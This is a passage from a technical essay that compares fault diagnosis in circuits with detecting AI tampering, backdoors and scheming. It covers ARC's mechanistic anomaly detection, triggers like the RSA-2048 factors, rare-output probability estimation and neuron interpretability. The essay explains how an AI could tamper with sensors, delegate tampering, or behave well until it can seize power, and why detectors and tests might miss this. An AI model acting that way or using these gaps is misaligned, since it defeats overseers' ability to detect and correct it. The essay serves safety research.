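When a sensor's data are missing, the model-based program leaves them out of its consistency tests. It may then keep a hypothesis that the missing data would have ruled out, but it never rejects a correct one because data are missing.

Scarl also describes a shortcut for cases where at most *N* parts can fail at once. If more than *N* sensors disagree with their predictions, broken sensors alone can't explain the disagreements. In the circuit, suppose F and G both read 10 and only one part has failed. The conflicts are {SF, A1, M1, M2} and {SG, A2, M2, M3}, so the failed part must be M2, the only member of both. The shortcut fails if the system uses the readings for control. For example, a faulty thermometer that keeps a heater running will make the other thermometers read high as well.

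Engineers at NASA have put the same idea into probabilistic form. *Sensor Validation using Bayesian Networks* (Mengshoel, Darwiche and Uckun, 2008) gives every component, including each sensor, a variable for whether it is healthy. In the paper's simplest example, a crew member commands a relay to close, but the feedback sensor reads open. Either the relay is stuck open, or it closed and the sensor is stuck. The model gives these two explanations equal probability.

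The program's answers in this example can also mislead when combined. It answers that the relay is stuck when asked only about the relay, and that the sensor is stuck when asked only about the sensor. Suppose each can fail only by sticking open, with probability 0.01. The chance that the relay is stuck is then 50.25 percent, slightly over half because it includes the rare case in which both have failed. The same is true of the sensor. Someone who combined the two answers would conclude that both are broken, which has a probability of about 0.5 percent.

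Mengshoel and colleagues use the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 to show what such a model might prevent. According to the accident report, the most probable cause was that the unfolding legs jolted the contact sensors. The controller treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the descent engine while the lander was still in the air. A program that treated the contact sensors as possibly faulty could have checked them against the lander's radar altimeter, which did not indicate a landing.

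NASA has tested diagnosis programs on a physical power system of the kind a spacecraft carries, with batteries, relays, circuit breakers, pumps and lights. Kurtoglu, Narasimhan and colleagues (2009), in *First International Diagnosis Competition*, describe a full version with 173 components and a smaller one with 37. The organizers made sensors stick at one value or read too high or too low, and broke other components as well. On the full system, the competition had 40 runs without faults, 40 with one fault, 30 with two and 10 with three. Ricks and Mengshoel (2009), in *The ProADAPT System in the 2009 Diagnostic Challenge Competition*, report over 96 percent accuracy on the two systems and an average diagnosis time of less than a second. That accuracy figure covers all kinds of faults, so it does not show how well their program did on sensors alone. No run had more than three faults, so the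 competition also never tested a case in which all the sensors gave false readings together.

### Faults that spread and faults that don't

Under either diagnosis, {SF} or {A1}, the meters should read 10 at F and 12 at G. For wire Y, inside the circuit, a meter fault and a component fault have different effects. Suppose a meter on Y shows 4 instead of 6. If M2 sent 4, both adders received it and both outputs should be 10. If only the meter is wrong, the adders received 6 and both outputs should be 12.

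*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) builds a general statistical method on this difference. Its model gives each variable a true value and a recorded value. A measurement anomaly replaces only the recorded value, so nothing downstream changes. A mechanistic anomaly replaces the true value, and the change can spread to whatever depends on it. The model treats anomalies as rare and independent, so it ranks explanations with fewer of them higher, much as GDE does.

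Their program, CALI, needs a graph of which variables influence which. It learns the normal relationships from data that already contain some anomalies, then looks for the anomalies that would make each odd record most probable. One test used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a known causal graph. When CALI was given that graph, its top-ranked candidates included about 87 percent of the true causes for moderate disturbances and 90 percent for strong ones. Reversing the direction of 20 links in the graph lowered these figures by 14 and 11 percentage points. When CALI had to learn the graph itself, the learned graph was very different from the true one, and on the strong disturbances CALI did worse than a method that ignores causal structure.

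The second real data set, measurements of 11 proteins and related molecules in human immune cells, had much weaker disturbances. CALI ranked only about 19 percent of the true causes at the top with the accepted graph, and 24 percent with one it learned. Among the causes it detected correctly, it distinguished bad readings from real changes in 86 and 90 percent of cases, respectively, where guessing would give 50 percent.

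One New York taxi trip is recorded as covering 9.4 miles in 0.2 minutes, which is over three times the speed of sound. The fare was $2.50 and the pickup and drop-off points almost coincide, so CALI flags the recorded distance as the error. Another trip, of 1.8 miles, cost $52. Here the tip and the total are in line with the fare, so CALI classifies the fare as a real anomaly rather than a recording error. This is correct, because trips to and from Kennedy airport have a flat fare of $52.

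The flat fare is an anomaly but not a fault, and the vault's owner needs exactly this distinction. In Suhr and colleagues' terms, altering a camera is a measurement anomaly, while a new defense that really protects the diamond is a mechanistic one. In Christiano's "mechanistic anomaly detection," the word refers to the network's own mechanism, so a detector may flag both. (Neither source compares the two uses.)

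Even with unlimited data, Suhr and colleagues' method can't tell the two types apart for a variable that influences nothing else in the model. F is such a variable, so a bad adder A1 and a bad meter SF look the same. The model also assumes that readings have no effect on the system. If a guard watches the camera feed and goes home when the picture looks fine, a false picture changes what happens next, so the test based on spreading no longer works as intended.

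### When all the readings agree

These methods need at least one reading that disagrees with the others or with the design. Suppose A1 has failed, so F is really 10, but someone has adjusted SF to show 12. Both readings now match the design, so there is no conflict, and the only minimal diagnosis is that everything works, including the meter. Component faults that cancel each other can produce the same result, but in that case the outputs really are correct, while here F is still 10.

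Adding meters does not solve the problem if one person can reach them all. With meters on all five wires, the intruder can work out from the design that they should show 6, 6, 6, 12 and 12, and set them to those values. The control engineers' exoneration assumption would then clear all five components and all five meters. CALI would also miss the tampering, because it would treat a complete set of false readings that follows the normal relationships as a normal record. Suhr and colleagues found that CALI's performance held up when pairs of variables went wrong together, but the altered values in that test were still unusual.

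Redundant meters protect against accidental failures. Suppose a meter fails with probability 0.01 and a failed meter shows one of 15 wrong values at random. The chance that it hides the fault in A1 by showing exactly 12 is 1 in 1,500. If three independent meters measure F, the chance that all three do so is about 1 in 3.4 billion. This calculation doesn't apply to an intruder who sets all three in one visit. A fourth meter would make accidental failures 1,500 times less likely to hide the fault, but the intruder would only have to adjust one more meter.

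The readings then contain no trace of the theft. But a network that predicts the readings from a plan may have to infer that the plan includes tampering, because the tampering is why the cameras will show a diamond. The Alignment Research Center has made two proposals for using that inference.

### Where two causal histories meet

Christiano's 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center concludes that a single sensor is not enough. The picture of the diamond comes at the end of a chain of events: nobody breaks in, the diamond stays put, and light from it reaches the camera. Nothing in the picture indicates that the diamond staying put is the step the owner cares about, so a detector may treat a clever defense like tampering.

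Christiano adds a pressure plate under the diamond. The camera and the plate work in different ways, but both depend on whether the diamond is still there. If we trace each reading back through its causes, the first cause the two readings share is that the diamond is safe.

To use this, Christiano requires the usual explanation to account for both sensors looking undisturbed *together*, instead of for one picture. As before, the rule searches the plausibly good sets of reasons for the one that explains the least about the new input, but it now considers only sets that also explain each sensor's reading separately on that input.

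| | Clever defense | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Why the camera looks right | The defense kept the diamond safe | Someone altered the camera |
| Why the plate looks right | The defense kept the diamond safe | Someone altered the plate |
| Why both look right together | The diamond is safe | The set can leave this unexplained |
| Result | Pass | Flag |

On the trusted set, the sensors agree because both respond to the diamond, so every plausibly good set must include the link from the diamond's safety to the agreement. When a clever defense stops a thief, the new condition forces the set to include the defense, because neither reading can be explained without it. Once the set includes the fact that the defense kept the diamond safe, the agreement follows. Under tampering, the set can include the changes to the camera and the plate but omit that the same tampering caused both, with almost no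 loss on the trusted set. The agreement on the new input then looks like a coincidence, and the detector flags it.

The circuit offers a partial parallel. When F and G both read 10 and only one part has failed, the fault must be M2, which feeds both outputs. Christiano also traces two readings back to a shared cause, but his readings are good rather than bad.

Whether the proposal works depends on how explanations divide an effect among its causes, which the center had not settled. Christiano thought the proposal looked plausible for simple methods such as cumulant propagation, but had mostly set it aside until the center settled this question.

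The choice of sensors also matters, though the post largely leaves open how. With two cameras and no plate, both readings trace back to the light coming from whatever is in the vault, so a good fake would satisfy both cameras for what counts as the normal reason. With a plate, the thief must also match the object's weight. If the thief manages this, the result may depend on whether the network represents "an object with this look and weight" as a single thing. Christiano's answer to the general worry is that the real world contains far more relationships than two sensors do.

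The post suggests a small experiment that would include such a fake. In a simulated grid, a robot can push rocks of various colors and weights, and a diamond sits on a plate that measures the weight on it. Two cameras report the color of whatever is in front of them. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. A detector would have to distinguish plans that trap the robber from plans that push diamond-colored objects in front of the cameras and something of the right weight onto the plate.

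### Interrupting the tampering

The center's later proposal assumes that tampering works only if it is complete. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* explains the idea. Suppose an AI's plan protects the diamond by locking the door and barring the window. If we delete one of these actions and the thief gets in, both cameras will show an empty vault. Now suppose the plan lets the thief take the diamond and alters both cameras to hide the theft. If we delete one alteration, one camera will show a diamond and the other will show an empty vault.

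The test is to give the predictor parts of the plan and check what it predicts the cameras would show. If any part leads to pictures that contradict each other, the plan involves tampering. In the language of diagnosis, which the post doesn't use, running part of the plan creates the conflict that the finished tampering hides. This is possible because the predictor's owner can run it again on part of a plan, whereas a technician can't make an intruder repeat a visit and stop halfway.

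The former researcher calls the idea clever but has four objections. The first is that nobody has said how to do it. If the plan were in English, one could delete sentences, but the proposal assumes that the AI writes its plans in a form people can't read. One could still make crude deletions, or add random noise to the AI's activations and look for contradictions. The former researcher thinks such experiments are very promising but sees little connection between them and the center's work on explanations.

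Another objection is that a plan with 20 actions has more than a million subsets. The former researcher expects that an efficient search could avoid testing them all, and a simple case supports this. Suppose two separate actions alter two cameras, and we keep or drop each action at random. Half the time we keep exactly one of them, which reveals the contradiction. The chance of missing it in ten random trials is 1 in 1,024.

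The third objection is that this calculation fails if the AI delegates the job. An AI might hire people to alter the cameras, or build another AI to do it. Both cameras are then altered if the hiring stays in the plan, and neither is if it's deleted, so the pictures never disagree. The center hopes to delete parts of the *explanation* instead of parts of the plan. The explanation would include "the hired people will alter the first camera" and a separate statement about the second. But the former researcher never understood how such deletions would work. For example, an honest defense succeeds partly because gravity is constant, and it's unclear what the cameras would show if that fact were deleted. The former researcher acknowledges that there may be a better version of the proposal that they failed to grasp.

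The last objection concerns a robber who tries to steal the diamond and make both cameras show it still in place. The AI's plan, which is entirely honest, is to guard the diamond and both cameras. The table shows what happens if we keep only part of this plan.

| Actions kept | Where the diamond is | Camera 1 | Camera 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | In the vault | Diamond | Diamond |
| Guard the diamond | In the vault | Diamond (faked) | Diamond (faked) |
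| Guard camera 1 | Stolen | Empty | Diamond (faked) |
| None | Stolen | Diamond (faked) | Diamond (faked) |

In the third row the cameras disagree, so the test rejects the honest plan. The center acknowledges this weakness and has no solution, though the former researcher considers the other problems more worrying. Excusing contradictions that come from the robber's tampering rather than the AI's would also excuse an AI that had hired the robber.

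## Intermittent faults and rarely triggered behaviors

A correct answer shows that a part is normal under only one of Poole's two meanings of "normal." If a normal part only has to give the right answer on this occasion, one correct answer is enough. If it has to work on every occasion, a correct answer doesn't rule out a fault, because a faulty part can sometimes give the right answer.

GDE uses the stricter meaning. De Kleer and Williams allow a faulty part to work on some inputs and fail on others, but they exclude parts that spontaneously change their behavior. They also assume that a value stays the same once measured.

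### How a later reading can clear the faulty part

Suppose multiplier M1 in the circuit of multipliers and adders has a loose connection, so it sometimes outputs 4 instead of 6. M1 outputs 4 while the technician measures F = 10 and G = 12 at the circuit's outputs. A minute later, the connection holds while the technician measures M1's output, X, so X is 6. GDE treats the three readings as simultaneous. If M1 output 6 while F was 10, M1 can't be the only fault, so the probability that A1 alone is faulty rises to 0.942, as in de Kleer and Williams's long example with the same readings. The technician then replaces A1, which was working, and leaves M1 in place.

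Kuhn, de Kleer and Liu, in *Online Model-based Diagnosis for Multiple, Intermittent and Interaction Faults*, describe a similar problem in a printing press that sends sheets of paper along different routes. A sheet that passes through modules A and B fails. A sheet that passes through B and C comes out fine, and so does a sheet that passes through A alone. If no fault is intermittent, the second sheet shows that B and C work, and the third shows that A works, so no faulty module can explain why the first sheet failed.

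Their program responds by withdrawing a general assumption about faults. Either some module fails intermittently, or A and B cause trouble only together. They illustrate such an "interaction fault" with a candy factory, where one machine leaves a tiny rip in the wrapper and the next has a small protrusion that sometimes catches on the rip. Each machine works well enough alone, and repairing either one solves the problem.

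A more cautious way to combine tests is to keep their values separate. *Integrating multiple observation sets into consistency-based diagnosis* (Wotawa) requires a diagnosis to be consistent with every set of observations but allows a wire to carry different values in different sets. A faulty M1 can then output 4 in one test and 6 in another. In Wotawa's example, a full adder has an or-gate stuck at 0. One failed test leaves two possible single faults, and six tests together leave only the or-gate.

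The drawback is that tests with correct results generally contribute nothing to the diagnosis. For example, a roller that has fed a thousand sheets without a jam remains as suspect as one that has fed none.

### The probability that a faulty part works

De Kleer's *Diagnosing Multiple Persistent and Intermittent Faults* adds to GDE's failure probability *p* for each component a second probability, *g*, that the component works correctly on a given occasion when it is faulty. For example, if a printer roller has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being worn, and a worn roller slips once in 100 sheets, then *p* is 0.00001 and *g* is 0.99. A persistent fault that always shows has *g* = 0.

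If only one component is faulty, Bayes's rule is simple to apply. For each suspect that could have made a reading wrong, we multiply its probability by *g* if the reading is correct and by 1 − *g* if it is wrong.

In de Kleer's example, every input to the full adder is 0, but the carry digit reads 1. The two and-gates and the or-gate each have a 1/3 probability of being the faulty component. The technician then reads the output of and-gate A1 ten times and gets the correct value, 0, every time. With *g* = 0.9, A1's weight falls to 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, while the other two keep a weight of 1. After rescaling, A1's probability is 0.148. If the fault had been persistent, a single 0 would have ruled out A1 as the only faulty component.

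A single reading of 1 at A1's output would show that A1 is faulty, because no other single fault can cause it. But if the or-gate is faulty, neither and-gate ever outputs a wrong value. The technician in de Kleer's example then needs about 56 readings to raise the probability that the or-gate is faulty to 0.9, and that probability never reaches 1.

In larger circuits, too, intermittent faults take many more readings to find than persistent ones. In a benchmark circuit with 160 gates, finding a persistent fault took 5.5 readings on average. Finding an intermittent fault with *g* = 0.9 took 94, even though de Kleer accepted a 10 percent chance of naming the wrong gate. Many real faults are much rarer than that. *Continuously estimating persistent and intermittent failure probabilities* (de Kleer, Kuhn and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a printer that leaves one page in 1,000 blank,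 a fault its owner would find unacceptable but that is hard to diagnose because it occurs so rarely.

De Kleer also estimates *g* from past observations, as the share of occasions when a suspect worked. He counts a correct reading only if an error by that suspect would have changed it. When all the adder's inputs are 0, a wrong 1 from gate X1 would not change A2's output, because A2's other input is 0. A correct carry digit is therefore no evidence about X1.

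### Estimating *g* from test runs

When there are several faults, it is harder to tell which one made a run fail. *Diagnosing Intermittent Faults Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Abreu and van Gemund, 2009) addresses this problem for software. The components are lines of code, and the data show only which lines ran in each test and whether the test passed. Most software is deterministic, but the data leave out the values those lines handled, so a bug that matters only for negative numbers will look intermittent.

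The program Barinel takes each candidate set of faulty lines and assigns every line *j* in it a value *g*ⱼ. The probability that a test passes is the product of *g*ⱼ over the faulty lines that ran, and the probability that it fails is one minus that product. Barinel chooses the values that make the recorded results most probable. If one suspect line ran in four tests and three passed, the probability of those results is *g*³(1 − *g*), which is highest at *g* = 3/4.

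For two suspects, they give this example:

| Suspect lines that ran | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | Fail | 1 − *g*₁ |
| Both | Fail | 1 − *g*₁*g*₂ |
| Second | Pass | *g*₂ |
| First | Pass | *g*₁ |

The product of the four probabilities is largest when *g*₁ = 1/3 and *g*₂ = 1. Under this fit, the first line caused both failures and the second is harmless.

Tests that pass can change a diagnosis completely. In a version of the compression program gzip with two planted faults, 12 of 210 tests failed. A method that assumes persistent faults ranked line 1347 first, because that line alone could account for all 12 failures. Barinel put line 1347 far down the list because it had also run in 189 tests that passed, and ranked the two faulty lines first.

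Abreu and van Gemund tested ten programs with one to five planted faults. They measured wasted effort, the percentage of a program's lines that a developer would inspect and find healthy before finding the faults. The table shows four of the programs.

| Program | Lines | One fault: persistent model | One fault: Barinel | Five faults: persistent model | Five faults: Barinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
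| space | 9,564 | 19.5 | 1.7 | 34.3 | 7.4 |
| gzip | 5,680 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 10.2 | 4.3 |
| sed | 14,427 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 9.3 | 1.4 |
| schedule2 | 299 | 29.3 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 34.9 |

For five faults in the program space, this means about 700 wasted lines instead of about 3,300. Most of the gain comes from allowing for intermittent faults at all, since two earlier methods that did so with cruder estimates of *g* wasted 9.5 and 9.9 percent. Barinel had the best result, or tied for it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. It did worse than the persistent model on schedule2 with several faults, where nearly every failing test ran all the faulty lines, so the faults behaved like a single fault.

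Every planted fault in these experiments was active in at least one failed test, so the results don't show what the method would do with a fault that had never caused a failure.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a part has a prior probability *p* of being faulty and has just completed *n* independent runs without an error, each of which would have revealed a failure. By Bayes's rule, the probability that it is faulty is now

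*p* *g*ⁿ / (*p* *g*ⁿ + 1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.01, the result depends heavily on *g*:

| *g* | Clean runs | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0037 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.0000004 |
| 1 − 10⁻⁹ | 1,000,000 | 0.00999 |

A hundred clean runs are some evidence against a fault that appears once in a hundred runs. If a fault appears only once in a billion runs, a million clean runs are almost no evidence against it, and halving the odds that it is present would take about 693 million.

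If we don't know *g*, we can't determine it from the clean runs. The most likely value after any number of clean runs is *g* = 1, a fault that never shows, which leaves the probability at 0.01 however many runs we add. If we treat every value of *g* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the average of *g*ⁿ is 1/(*n* + 1), and a million clean runs reduce the probability to about 1 in 100 million. The two answers differ by a factor of a million because they use different assumptions about *g* that we can't check with clean runs.

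We can avoid the prior if we only bound the failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard confidence interval to the rate of harmful answers from language models. After *n* clean samples, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − (α/2)^(1/*n*), where 1 − α is the confidence level. For a million clean samples and 99 percent confidence, the limit is about 5.3 in a million, so a service that answers a million queries a day could still produce about five failures a day. The limit is valid only if future cases come from the same source as the tests.

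### Triggers and random sampling

De Kleer distinguishes two sources of intermittency. Some faults involve a random physical process and would look intermittent in any model. Others look intermittent only because the model leaves something out, such as an accidental connection between two wires.

A backdoor in a neural network is the same kind of fault as the accidental connection, though de Kleer doesn't discuss networks. With fixed weights, a network assigns the same scores to its possible outputs each time it receives the same input. If it misbehaves once in a billion inputs, the difference is in the input, and it will misbehave again whenever someone repeats that input.

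Language models usually add real randomness at the last step, when a program picks each word at random according to the model's scores. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when the program always picked the top-scoring word, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent when they drew 10,000 random answers to each request.

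A rate like *g* makes sense for the random part but can be badly misleading for a backdoor. "Once in a billion" is an average over some population of inputs, and an attacker who knows the trigger doesn't draw from that population. The rate can also change without an attacker. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A test in 2026 might contain almost no inputs that trigger the change, while in 2032 nearly every input could.

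### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

The clean-record calculation needs a value of *g* for a failure that nobody has seen. Low probability estimation tries to supply one by studying the network itself. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, defines the task as estimating

Pr[*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1],

where *x* is a random input from a stated distribution, *M* is the network, and *C* is a test that returns 1 for the unwanted output. Ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero for such an event, whether its true probability was 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

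One remedy is importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues apply it to randomly sampled answers. They alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model was 1,000 times as likely to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of an answer. The method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

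Nazeri and colleagues instead search for harmful answers and add up their exact probabilities. However poor the search, the total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, so a total near zero doesn't prove that the model is safe.

Wu and Hilton's task concerns rare *inputs*, which makes it closer to the backdoor problem. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested methods for this task on transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose outputs with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Earlier researchers had established these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs.

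Methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. An older method, QLD, avoids this problem by splitting each stored activation into two parts and recombining parts from different inputs as if they were independent. A thousand activations then give a million combinations. QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs.

Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks the rare event into a series of more likely steps. It starts with typical activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target output, makes slightly varied copies of them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If one activation in ten passes at each of nine steps, the estimate is one in a billion. On average, its estimates were closer to the truth than QLD's, but they were more scattered. Some were far too low because the method relies on a simplified model of which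 activations are typical. QLD did better when Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, as anyone looking for a backdoor would probably want to do.

The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid sampling. Wu and colleagues' 2026 method for random networks is a step toward this, and *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its advantage over sampling is even greater for rare events than for averages. According to the center's 2026 overview, the larger plan is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

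In *Low Probability Estimation*, David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the center, is pessimistic about this plan. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about 8 of every trillion prompts. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times as high. The correlation depends on the prompts people write, so the model's weights may contain no information about it. The center replies that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model itself "knows," but Matolcsi could not pin down what that means during his year there.

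### Judging one input as it arrives

Even a perfect risk estimate can miss a well-chosen trigger. Matolcsi repeats Christiano's example of an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to code breakers. Someone may eventually find the factors, and the AI can check them by multiplying. But a test distribution built before then will give the correct factors an astronomically small probability, so the estimated risk will be just as small. That estimate would be correct for the test distribution but useless once someone finds the factors. Matolcsi reports that the center acknowledges the problem and, as far as Matolcsi knows, has no proposed solution.

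Here, detecting anomalies is easier than certifying the network in advance, although the posts don't compare the two in these terms. Certification requires a claim about every input the network might receive, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens. A detector has to judge only the current prompt. It doesn't need to guess the factors of RSA-2048, because whoever wants to use the trigger must supply them. The network must then recognize the factors and act on them, which it didn't do on the trusted set, and the detector can inspect the activations from that calculation.

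One reading taken while an intermittent fault is showing is more useful than a thousand taken while it is hidden. A detector that runs on every input always takes a reading when the fault shows, an advantage de Kleer's technician lacks.

The advantage has limits. The detector must finish before the output can do harm, and if the first harmful act is irreversible, the detector must catch that one. When triggers are rare, false alarms can also far outnumber real ones. If one input in a billion contains the trigger and the detector wrongly flags one ordinary input in a thousand, it will raise about a million false alarms for each input that contains the trigger. Experiments are needed to measure how often real detectors miss planted backdoors.

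### When the motive never changes

Judging inputs one at a time also assumes that the first harmful act has a different cause from the harmless ones before it. That may be false if, as in Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, an AI's good behavior and its later betrayal both serve the aim of gaining power. Such a system looks normal on every trusted input because it gives the right answer, but it was never normal in the sense of working correctly on every occasion. Its motive is a persistent fault that rarely produces harmful behavior.

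As a toy example, suppose a system estimates its chance of seizing power and cooperates whenever that chance is below 90 percent. On the trusted set, the chance is always below 1 percent. One day it is 95 percent, and the system stops cooperating. The difficulty is that whether this betrayal fits the usual explanation depends on what the explanation includes. The betrayal fits if the explanation is only "the system compares its chance with 90 percent and acts accordingly," but does not fit if the explanation also includes "and the chance is low."

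The narrower explanation will also flag harmless behavior. For example, an honest system might refuse any request it judges more than 90 percent likely to cause serious harm. If no trusted input came near that threshold, the system's first refusal would have the same structure as the betrayal, since in both cases a familiar comparison gives a new result. Matolcsi expects this trade-off between false alarms and missed betrayals, and doubts that there has to be a line separating harmless behavior from betrayal.

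The trusted set may not be clean, either. Matolcsi points out that a scheming system could already have taken small subversive actions during training without anyone noticing, so the later betrayal would have precedents. Under Christiano's rule, if those actions accounted for more than ε of the effect on the trusted set, the detector could accept their mechanism as normal.

In the center's easier problem, a fast model's answer is an anomaly if a slow, trusted model would give a different one. This definition doesn't depend on the fast model's motive, but the detector must recognize anomalies without running the slow model. Matolcsi's example is a strong chess program whose trusted counterpart searches every possible continuation of the game. The two often choose the same move. To catch the fast program when it deliberately plays a bad move, a detector would have to find something in the program's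 activations that corresponds to the exhaustive search, and Matolcsi can't imagine what that would be.

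## Why a neural network has no ready-made list of components

A technician who diagnoses the circuit of multipliers and adders never has to ask what its parts are. The design lists five, and every conflict and every diagnosis is a set of names from that list. The classical theory starts from four things that a designer has already supplied:

- A fixed set of parts, which Reiter requires before diagnosis can start.
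- A model of each part that holds in any context. A working multiplier turns 2 and 3 into 6 wherever it sits.
- The connections. Hamscher and Davis found that the diagnosis programs of the 1980s assumed a complete and correct description of how the components interact.
- A standard of correct behavior. De Kleer and Williams define troubleshooting as working out why "a correctly designed piece of equipment" fails to do its job.

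Even a circuit can have more than one list of parts. Hamscher and Davis point out that the same device can be described as chips joined by wires or as logic gates joined by electrical connections, and that the two descriptions lead to different suspects. An engineer who can only replace whole chips will prefer the chip description. Both are legitimate because the designer knows what each chip and each gate is meant to do.

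### Solder between two wires

A bridge fault is a stray solder connection between two wires. Every listed part works, but the device malfunctions because of a connection missing from the description. Reiter's theory can't handle such faults, which Randall Davis had already analyzed in digital circuits.

In an example of the problem (not Davis's own), solder joins the output wires of two adjacent inverters on a board. In this kind of circuit, a 0 on either wire pulls both down to 0.

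| Inputs | Correct outputs | Outputs with the bridge | Inverter that looks faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | First |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | Second |

The only minimal diagnosis for the two tests together is that both inverters are faulty. The technician replaces both, and the new ones fail in the same way. The technician can't tell from the calculation that the true fault isn't on the list.

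Davis's program starts by assuming that a single component has failed. Here no single faulty inverter can explain both tests, so the program drops another assumption, that signals travel only along the wires in the diagram. It then uses a second description of the device, its physical layout, because solder can only join things that are close together. On a chip with two rows of seven pins, only 12 of the 91 pairs of pins are neighbors in the same row.

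De Kleer and Williams allow a diagnosis to withdraw the assumption that there are no short circuits. An engineer could therefore add the 12 neighboring pairs to the list of things that might be faulty, and the usual method would find the bridge. But someone must first think of bridges and know the layout.

### Complete connections that rule nothing out

In a network running on sound hardware, one number can affect another only through an operation in the code. The owner's description of the connections is therefore complete, whereas in a circuit, stray solder can add a connection that the design doesn't show.

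It is also nearly useless for finding suspects. A bad reading at F points to only three components because no wire leads to F from M3 or A2. In the simplest layered network, every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, so tracing back from a bad output reaches every unit in the earlier layers. Hamscher and Davis describe a similar difficulty with parts such as resistors, which have no input or output side. A single prediction may then depend on much of the device, so tracing back rules out few suspects. The comparison with neural networks is this report's, not theirs. A researcher could ignore connections with small weights, but would have no design to justify the cutoff.

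### Whether neurons can serve as parts

A network's units, called neurons, are easy to count, but for years most researchers thought they were the wrong parts to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes finding the correct components as the first step in understanding a network, and rejects neurons because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

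The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. On that view, the real parts are hidden, and researchers need a second network to recover them. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, which learns a long list of "features" and expresses each set of activations as a combination of a few of them.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, misread the early evidence. His team at Goodfire ran preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles." They estimated that about 90 percent of poles have one main function, another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about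 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable.

Cammarata thinks most of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that extend one idea step by step. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy." The cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review.

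Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, "iy" plus "do it yourself" could count as one job or two, whereas for a gate the answer would be in the designer's specification.

*Media Monitor* also reports two skeptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the top models' inner workings. Hilton's figure may be compatible with Cammarata's, because identifying a neuron's main function is much less than explaining how thousands of neurons produce an answer together.

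More systematic measurements support part of Cammarata's case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's processing as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. They also used neurons to trace the circuits behind particular behaviors.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, studied a model that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many groups of neurons, known as experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron tested. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Switching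 a neuron off and substituting strong activations simulated from its description repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a substitution could fix. A multiplier's description would score 100 percent on both tests of the descriptions. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) ran the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in error. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest version to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group also noted that Goodfire's low figure left out an expert that is always on. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 8 percent.

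So even if every neuron has a clear function, explaining a single predicted token may involve 286,000 of them. By comparison, the largest circuit in the hitting-set benchmarks of Pill and colleagues had 880 gates.

### Descriptions that hold in any context

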